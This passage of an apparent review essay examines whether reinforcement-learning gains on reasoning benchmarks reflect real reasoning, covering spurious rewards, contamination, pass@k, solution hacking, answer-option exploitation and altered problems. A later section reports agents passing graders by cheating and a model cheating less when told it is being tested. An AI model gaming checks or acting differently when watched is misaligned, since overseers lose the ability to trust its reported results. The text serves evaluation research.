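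Training a base model brought larger gains. Oat-Zero and LIMR gained 15 and 12 points on MATH-500, far too much to be chance on a test of 500 problems. They also gained 7 and 10 points on the 2024 AIME exam but nothing on the 2025 exam, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting. This is plausible, but the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, already did much worse on the 2025 exam. That exam may have been harder for it, or it may have memorised some of the 2024 problems. A small real improvement is also hard to detect when a model solves fewer than three questions out of 30.

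Some results were more encouraging. Open Reasoner Zero, which was also trained by reinforcement learning from a base model, beat Alibaba's own instruction-trained version of the same base model on five of the six benchmarks and scored 15.7% against 7.3% on AIME 2025. Models trained on stronger models' worked solutions also kept more of their gains on the newer exam.

A gain can also look too large because the starting score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers gave starting scores that were much too low, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when the untrained model was tested properly. (Prabhu also worked on *A Sober Look*, which supplied some of the comparison scores.) A base model may lose points because it puts its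 answer in the wrong place or stops too early. Training can fix these faults, but so can a better prompt, and fixing them does not make the model better at mathematics.

### Rewarding answers at random

In *Spurious Rewards*, the most surprising of those seven papers, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the usual reward for correct answers, and then with rewards that contained little or no information about correctness.

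| When the model got a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| It matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| At random, half the time | 21.4 |
| It put any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The random rewards couldn't have taught the model which solutions were right, but someone who saw only the 21.4-point rise might have concluded that the training taught it to reason.

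Much of the rise may come from the low starting score. Shao and colleagues measured the model at 49.4% before reinforcement learning, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same model at 64.3%. In Shao and colleagues' tests, training with random rewards raised the score to about 71%, and training with correct rewards raised it to about 78%. Measured from 64.3%, the gains are roughly 6 and 14 points. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different prompts and software, but it suggests that better testing alone could have produced about two-thirds of the gain from random rewards.

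The effect also depended on the model. Random and wrong rewards generally didn't raise the scores of Meta's Llama models or of OLMo, a family with public training data, and sometimes lowered them. Shao and colleagues then tried two published methods, one that trains on a single example and another that rewards a model's most common answer. Both worked well on Qwen models and usually failed on others. A team that tests a new reward only on Qwen therefore can't tell whether the reward caused the improvement.

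Shao and colleagues attribute the higher scores from random rewards to GRPO, the training algorithm, which limits how far the probability of each word can move in one round of training. Without that limit, random rewards should cancel out, because they favour good and bad attempts equally. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20%. A word with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and on average the algorithm pushes it back if it drifts past either end. For a word at 0.85, the upper end is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the average push can only be upwards. Words that the model already favoured therefore become even more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards no longer raised scores reliably.

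### Remembered problems or an existing habit?

If random rewards strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, Qwen must have had some tendency that raises scores on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues point to its habit of writing Python code. Before the training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code, although the model could not run it and had to predict the output itself. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with the uninformative rewards raised the share containing code above 90%. On average across the rewards, problems where the model switched from ordinary language to code accounted for 58% of its improvement.

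Shao and colleagues also made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15 points without any training but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by more than 21. When they withheld rewards from answers containing code, rewarding boxed answers no longer improved scores, but rewarding wrong answers still did on MATH-500. Code therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the researchers present it as a case study of one habit among several, which include avoiding repetition.

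Wu and colleagues think the model had mainly memorised the test. They gave it the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, often without having seen the question itself. On LiveMathBench, which was new, the figure was 2.0%. This is very strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show that contamination caused the gain from random rewards.

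To test that, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations, which no model could have seen. They trained Qwen on 700 of them and tested it on another 300. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, random rewards had little or no reliable effect, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. They conclude that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by getting the model to recall answers it had memorised.

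But the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in other ways. They are pure calculation, often with long decimal answers, and the model was so rarely exactly right that the researchers had to give partial credit for near misses. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help here, even if the model had memorised nothing. A fairer comparison would use new competition problems as hard as those in MATH-500, and AIME 2025 comes closest. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen with random rewards or wrong rewards, its score rose by 10.2 points in each case on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, the changes from all the rewards other than correctness ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. This fits the memory account, though the 2025 exam was also harder for Qwen before training.

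Qwen still did well when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems. Memorised answers would have been wrong for the new numbers, so this result favours a habit of using code as the explanation. But when the researchers reworded the problems with a different story, Qwen stopped using code. They suspect that its training data included many similar problems with solutions in code. If so, the habit itself came from material close to the test.

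Studies of the model's internals haven't settled the question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall, but its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. That assumes much of what the tests are supposed to show. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that random rewards work mainly by changing how varied the model's output is. The accounts are compatible, since the same training could strengthen both a habit and a memory. Under any of these accounts, the gain from random rewards isn't evidence of better reasoning. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

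Correct rewards produced larger gains on AIME 2025 and on new arithmetic, and they also helped OLMo. With correct rewards, Qwen's use of code rose at first and then fell as its answers in ordinary language became more accurate, so the training probably did more than reinforce an existing tendency to use code.

### One attempt or 256?

Even with correct rewards, RLVR might only make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. An ordinary benchmark score is pass@1. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

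Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B, so its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A, so average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems the trained model could.

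With so many attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss of this kind when they allowed models up to ten attempts. This doesn't conflict with the result from Yue and colleagues, whose base models usually needed more than ten attempts to catch up.

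Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning, and their evidence supports this for the models they tested. The gain in pass@1 is still real. Someone who asks a question once is much better off with a model that succeeds 90% of the time than with one that succeeds 10% of the time. A claim that training improved outcomes can therefore be true even if the training added no new abilities.

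### Can training add something new?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives base models credit for lucky answers. They counted an attempt only if its answer was correct and another language model judged its reasoning accurate and complete. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

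They also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose that a model uses sound and faulty reasoning equally often, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30% of the time. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.6. Sound reasoning gets an above-average reward, so training makes it more common. This works whenever sound reasoning is more likely than faulty reasoning to lead to the right answer. The experiment is less conclusive, because the judge may have marked down some of the base model's solutions that had the right idea but were incomplete. Yue and colleagues' readers did find valid solutions from the base model, but they checked only a few dozen problems.

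Longer training is another possible answer. Liu, Diao and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training uncovered strategies their base model couldn't reach. They found improvements even on tasks where the base model failed however many attempts it had, and the size of the improvement depended on how good the base model was at the task and how long it was trained. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* acknowledges that after thousands of training steps the gains shrank, and that the model stagnated or even got worse.

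Studies published in 2026 help to explain why the earlier results disagreed. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that RLVR usually makes about eight attempts at each training problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's chance of solving the problem on a single attempt is probably around 1/8, and its pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied, so that it fails on other problems it could solve before. In their experiment, most of the benefit came early. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

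Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it could solve before, so the total fell. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks. A full method based on this idea raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three questions. On the other three benchmarks, pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's. The results do show that a model can learn to solve new problems even when its total pass@256 falls.

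It is hard to say whether these successes are new. A model that fails all 256 attempts may still have a success rate of up to about 1%, so more attempts might have produced a solution. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually write almost any proof by chance. Whether an ability counts as "new" therefore depends partly on how many attempts the researcher allows.

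The distinction between new and more reliable abilities also blurs on long problems. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will solve a 20-step problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will solve the problem 36% of the time without having learned any new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that RLVR builds new abilities by improving the simpler ones they consist of. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment fits this argument. After training with correct rewards, Qwen did better on multi-step calculations than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model.

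Experiments on artificial problems give some of the clearest examples of learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model in stages on families of problems designed to require unfamiliar strategies, and the model reached a 100% pass rate on one family. By contrast, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, which is unsurprising for grade-school problems and is weak evidence about harder ones. In the same study, the model's formatting changed first and its reasoning improved more slowly. After an apparent plateau, another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under a lenient scoring rule.

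Two reviews reach similar conclusions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes RLVR as improving selection where the base model already succeeds, and possibly unlocking new behaviour near the edge of its competence. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that results depend on the task and the length of training, and that models sometimes improve by learning superficial shortcuts. The evidence so far seems to show that short training on familiar mathematics mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, while longer or better-targeted training can add abilities that the base model practically lacked.

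### From small models to the strongest ones

Nearly all this evidence comes from small open models. Wen and colleagues note that the cost of RLVR has kept most studies to models of up to 32 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues used only models of about 7 billion parameters and one set of training problems. Shao and colleagues suggest that RLVR teaches no new reasoning, but they limit this suggestion to "the compute scales of open-source post-training pipelines", and they trained for only 300 steps.

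There are good reasons to expect different results from the leading companies' models. A stronger base model gets more of the intermediate steps right, so training has more correct steps to reinforce. Companies can also train for longer and on more varied tasks. Yue and colleagues suggest that models might learn new strategies if they could act in an environment over several turns and see the results, and companies now build such environments for training. Experiments on Qwen2.5 therefore don't rule out that RLVR has given the strongest models new abilities.

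The warnings about measurement apply to models of any size. A 30-question exam gives imprecise scores, although the error shrinks as scores approach 100%. At 95% accuracy the standard error is about 4 points, or slightly more than one question. Researchers also can't tell from a higher pass@1 whether training added an ability or made an existing one more reliable. To find out, they would have to give the base model hundreds of attempts at the same problems, which outsiders can't do when a company keeps its base model private.

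## Does a right answer show that the model reasoned?

Most reasoning benchmarks and most RLVR use final-answer grading, which takes little effort and is consistent. It directly tests the outcome claim, but it supports the process claim only if models usually reach right answers by sound reasoning.

How strongly a right answer suggests that the model reasoned depends on how hard the problems are. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 50 of the 100 problems in a test and gets 90% of those right. It also gets 10% of the others right by guessing, remembering or making errors that cancel out. It then has 50 right answers, 45 of them from sound reasoning. If the same rates hold on a harder test, where it reasons soundly on only 10 problems in 100, it gets 18 right, nine of them by sound reasoning. A right answer can therefore be weaker evidence of reasoning on a hard test than on an easy one, although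 people tend to assume the opposite.

Mathematical olympiads avoid the problem by having people grade whole proofs, but this takes a lot of experts' time.

### Solution hacking

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, tried to measure how often leading models get the right answer without doing the reasoning that a problem is supposed to test. They call this solution hacking. They count a solution as a hack if its answer is right but, at an essential step, the model used a shortcut that experts would not accept as exercising the ability being tested. The shortcut must replace the step that the problem tests, not just an incidental calculation. It must also leave the answer without independent support, for example by showing only that the answer fits some of the problem's conditions.

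Whether a technique counts as a hack depends on how it is used, and a solution can differ from the official one without being a hack. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that this is 81% thallium, and stopped without checking the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). In a similar problem, a model first derived an equation that the unknown metal's atomic mass had to satisfy, then tried iron, checked all the conditions and ruled out the alternatives. Ren and colleagues count only the first solution as a hack, though both involved trying candidates.

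The most common shortcut in physics was to state a crucial formula or result from memory. One problem asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose unstretched length is zero. The model got stuck, wrote that it had seen the answer before and that it was a parabola, and added two lines of justification. The answer was right, so it would get full credit if only the final answer were graded. In chemistry, models mostly guessed a compound and checked it against the data. Searching through numbers or extending a pattern was common only in mathematics, where it made up about a quarter of the shortcuts.

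### Expert labels and model judges

The researchers took 300 solutions that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They included 107 that an early version of their automatic judge had flagged as hacks, so that the experts would see enough likely hacks. Each solution went to one expert with a PhD in the relevant subject, who labelled it without knowing the judge's verdict and later reviewed the label.

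The experts found hacking in 35.2% of the solutions. The rate was highest in mathematics (45.9%) and lowest in physics (26.5%). Because the sample contained extra flagged solutions, these figures don't measure how common hacking is in general.

Ren and colleagues used 180 of the labelled solutions to improve the judging instructions and kept the other 120 for a final check. The finished judge is a panel of the same three models and flags a solution if at least two of them classify it as a hack. No model judges its own solutions, so for those, both of the others must agree. The judges see the problem and the solution but not the correct answer.

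### How often did models take shortcuts?

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very hard questions written by experts.

These percentages include shortcuts that led to wrong answers, even though the definition of solution hacking covers only right ones. Models often guess when stuck, and many of those guesses are wrong. The comparison also mixes different sets of models, since only strong models did the easy problems, while both strong models and weaker ones such as GPT-4.1 did the harder problems. When the researchers counted only the strongest current version from each family, the rates still rose steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% and then 26.3%.

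The more relevant figure for benchmark scores is the share of right answers that the judges flagged. Ren and colleagues use it to calculate an adjusted accuracy, which counts only answers that are right and that the judges did not flag:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − flagged share of right answers)

GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the competition and HLE problems correctly, but the judges thought it hadn't properly derived 21.0% of those answers. Its adjusted accuracy, which doesn't count them as correct, is 38.0% (48.1% × 0.79).

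| Model | Accuracy | Flagged share of right answers | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first place to third, behind Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's position is less certain because it sat on the judging panel. Flagging one of its solutions required both other judges to agree, whereas flagging one of GPT-5.5's required any two of three, which makes Gemini's flag rate look lower by comparison.

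The researchers used a single judge from another company to compare successive versions of the same model family. The hacking rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 and 3.1. Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between versions 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

Ren and colleagues suspect that RLVR encourages guessing, though they haven't tested this. A guess sometimes earns a reward, while giving up never does. Wen and colleagues showed how rewarding only final answers can make sound reasoning more common, but the same reward reinforces any correct guess.

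### What happened when shortcuts were forbidden

If a model could have derived the answers it got by shortcuts, it should still get them right when told to derive them. Ren and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 attempts at competition and HLE problems by the three panel models. They tried four sets of instructions against shortcuts, all of which let the model say it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. The table compares the ordinary instructions with two of these. One forbade shortcuts but allowed exhaustive search where a problem called for it. The other, the strictest, made the model name its method in advance and mark each key step as derived or guessed.

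| Instructions | Accuracy | All solutions flagged | Adjusted accuracy | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0.0% |
| No shortcuts, justified search allowed | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Strictest | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell by 8.2 points but adjusted accuracy fell by only 3.4. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the lost score had come from shortcuts rather than successful reasoning. Consistent with this, wrong answers fell from 58.5% of attempts to 44.2%, so models mostly abstained on problems they would otherwise have got wrong.

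The strictest instructions also prevented some properly derived answers. In physics, where few right answers had come from shortcuts, adjusted accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. But another set of instructions raised adjusted accuracy on competition mathematics from 51.9% to 56.2%. The models could apparently derive some answers that they would normally have guessed, so taking a shortcut doesn't prove that a model couldn't have solved the problem without it.

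The instructions also in effect revealed what the judges would look for, so some of the fall in flagged solutions may come from models presenting the same method more carefully.

### How reliable are the judges?

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labelled solutions, but even a judge that called every solution clean would have agreed with them on about 65%. In chemistry, the panel did slightly worse than such a judge, with 64.9% agreement compared with 67%.

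The panel missed 40 (39%) of the 103 solutions that the experts considered hacks, and flagged 32 of the 190 that they considered clean. By the experts' labels, about a third of the panel's 95 flags were false alarms. These labels are uncertain because some cases were borderline and only one expert judged each solution, which leaves it unknown how often two experts would have agreed.

Ren and colleagues describe their hacking rates as lower bounds because the panel's missed hacks outnumbered its false flags. That holds only if hacking is common enough. Suppose the error rates stay the same and 100 of 1,000 solutions are hacks. The panel would catch 61 of them and wrongly flag about 150 clean solutions, so the reported rate would be 21% when the true rate is 10%.

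In practice the error rates vary, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems. When the researchers used the expert labels to correct their early judge's estimates, the hacking rate rose in all three subjects. So the published rates may well be too low, but comparing misses with false alarms doesn't guarantee it. GPT-5.5's adjusted accuracy of 38.0% is best read as a rough estimate.

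The paper's case study shows how hard it can be to say what counts as a hack. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model calculated the number's sixth root, about 200,162, looked for primes nearby, and multiplied sets of six until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model used a search instead of the number theory they think the problem was designed to test. They also object that the model checked only that its six primes multiplied to the given number.

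For this problem, however, that check is enough. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, so if six primes multiply to the given number, no other set of primes can. If the model did the arithmetic correctly, its check proved the answer. Looking near the sixth root was also sensible reasoning, since six consecutive primes of that size must be close together.

Anyone who wants to know whether a model's answers rest on valid arguments should count this solution as a success, even if the problem's author had another method in mind. Other examples in the paper are much clearer. When asked for the length of the longest tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle, one model stated a formula and checked it for four, six and eight points, but gave no argument that it holds for larger numbers.

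A solution can avoid shortcuts and still contain mistakes. The researchers used a program to look for incorrect steps in 117 solutions that had right answers and took no shortcuts, and it flagged errors in 53.0% of them. Some of those flags may be wrong, but the result is another reason not to take a right answer as proof that every step was valid.

### Choosing from a list of answers

Many benchmarks list the possible answers, so a model can find the right one without deriving it. If the question is which of 2, 3, 4 and 5 solves x³ − 2x = 21, a model can try each number without knowing how to solve the equation.

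Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared the scores of 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, with and without answer options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters typically scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options before reasoning. OpenAI's o3 had less room to improve, since it scored 77.3% without the options.

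Random guessing explains only part of this gain. A model that can answer 60% of questions without options, and guesses the rest from four options each, would score 70%. Nearly every model scored higher than this calculation predicts. Working out an answer and then picking the nearest option also explains only part of the gain. Reasoning models did this on about 23% of the questions they got right only with the options.

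The marking may have exaggerated the gap, because the program that checked free-form answers could reject a right answer written in an unexpected form, whereas a letter is easy to mark. Another comparison largely avoids this problem. Models first reasoned without the options, then saw them and had to pick a letter immediately. All but one still did worse than when they could see the options while reasoning, even after the researchers allowed for what the models could infer from the options alone. This comparison covered only models that can answer without reasoning first, which excludes o3.

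Some models did better than chance even without seeing the question. Given only the answer options, Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% this way, compared with 50% for guessing. Models may have remembered some of these questions from training, but the wording of the options can also give away the answer.

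Raman and colleagues replaced the correct option in some questions with a statement that no other option was correct. In a version of the test where reasoning models had already worked through the question, most of their scores fell by 2 to 15 points. Using harder wrong options was a less reliable remedy. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, compared with four in MMLU, but many models could still infer something from the options alone.

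Ruling out wrong options is a form of reasoning too, and people do it in exams. But a multiple-choice score supports only a narrow outcome claim, that the model can pick the right answer from a list. People seldom need this from a chatbot. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations that found only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions.

*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* also found that the wrong option a model picks is often a poor indication of the mistake it made, according to the summary of the version presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

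### Right grids, wrong rules

Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute asked models to explain the rule behind each answer. Their paper, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), used the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside or above and below.

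The researchers tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sorted the models' rules into those that used the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The models received the colours as numbers, which served only to tell them apart. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often, put them in order and take the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it could easily fail if the colours had different numbers.

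With text input and access to programming tools, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its right grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was similar for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. The researchers couldn't classify nearly a fifth of the people's rules, and excluding those raises the human figure to about 9%, which is still only a third of o3's.

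The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people saw pictures while the models got numbers. People given the numbers might also have used accidental patterns in them. The models' rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers repeated 48 test cases three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of them. A stated rule may therefore be a poor guide to how the model would solve the same puzzle next time. Even with these caveats, a correct grid isn't good evidence that the model used the intended concept.

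When the models received the puzzles as images, final-answer grading instead understated their grasp of the concepts. o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, so it often identified the rule without managing to produce the new grid.

More test grids per puzzle make it harder for a model to succeed with a rule that works only by accident. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and checked by hand that the examples made each rule clear. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

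In some of these failures, the model had probably found the right rule but drawn a grid incorrectly. A model that found the rule and drew each grid correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right in only 35% of puzzles. The study also covered only models that anyone can download, and the leading commercial models may be more consistent. Still, the gap between 93% and 23% suggests that one right grid is weak evidence that a model has found a general rule.

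### Does written reasoning show how the model got there?

Ren and colleagues, like Beger and colleagues, had to rely on what the models wrote. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. It may not be faithful, since a model can guess an answer and then write a convincing derivation, or leave out a step it relied on.

Beger and colleagues found that, in over 90% of the cases examined, the rule a model stated would produce the grid it gave. This is some evidence that the models used the rules they stated, but a rule generated afterwards to fit the grid would also produce it.

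Ren and colleagues' experts found a plainly unfaithful solution in which the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, although the number is 23² × 1867. The automatic judge accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and saw that it was false. Written reasoning can also reveal a shortcut. For example, GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had memorised a hidden requirement in SWE-bench Verified.

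Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its own account. Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B represented puzzles more similarly when they required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects. At the layer where this was clearest, a puzzle with the same operation was the closer match in 73.4% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. The researchers point out that this is a correlation and doesn't show that the model uses these representations to solve the puzzles.

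### Passing the check without doing the task

Agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, sometimes pass an automatic grader's checks without doing what they were asked. A passing score therefore doesn't prove that the agent completed the task, let alone that it reasoned.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench* with the impossible coding tasks that Reiter cites, which a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, 54% of those in which the tests contradicted each other, and only 2.9% of shorter programming problems with one wrong expected result.

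How often models took shortcuts depended heavily on their instructions. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 took shortcuts 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. Letting it stop and ask for human help cut its rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. As with Ren and colleagues' option to abstain, models took fewer shortcuts when they had an acceptable way to give up.

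NIST, the US standards agency, reports that models' performance on ordinary benchmarks run by Scale AI fell by about 15% when the company blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmarks. Evaluators can also check for cheating by reading the records of models' attempts. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, says it does this before publishing its estimates of models' abilities, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected those estimates.

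Some of the newest models cheat much less than others. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which reports how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks. According to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

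These figures mainly compare companies, and Grok's result shows that a recent model can still cheat often. The one sign of improvement over time is the 8.0% rate of Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which is newer than Gemini 3.8 Flash but may differ from it in more than age.

A low cheating rate may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to one task telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and covered a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If the effect is general, models that rarely cheat in tests may cheat more often in ordinary use.

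## What does it show when a model fails an altered problem or a puzzle?

A right answer may not prove that a model reasoned, so many critics of benchmarks look for failures instead. They alter familiar problems or set puzzles, and treat failure as a sign that models only match patterns. Fodor recommends such adversarial tasks, which researchers design to be hard for models, and concludes from the results that models lack robust competence in many kinds of reasoning. He compares the tasks to psychologists' experiments on biases in human judgement. But people who fail those experiments can still reason, so a model's failure should be interpreted with caution too.

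### New names and numbers

The best-known altered benchmark is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), from a team at Apple. *GSM-Symbolic* turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates, so that a program could fill in new names and numbers. In one original problem, a collection of 62 toys includes 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and the other 14 are bouncy balls. The template keeps the additions and subtraction but changes the quantities. The team generated 50 versions of each problem, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models.

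They also made some problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. The longer version adds that the price falls to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and that any bill above $10 gets a 25% discount, so the same call costs $18.

A third set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that should make no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

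| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

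Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models of the time were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead tried to copy steps from their training data. The table gives mixed support for this. Changing the names and numbers hardly affected GPT-4o's score and slightly raised Llama3-8b-instruct's. Adding two clauses greatly lowered the small models' scores but not o1-preview's, while the irrelevant clause lowered every model's score.

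### Was there a drop to explain?

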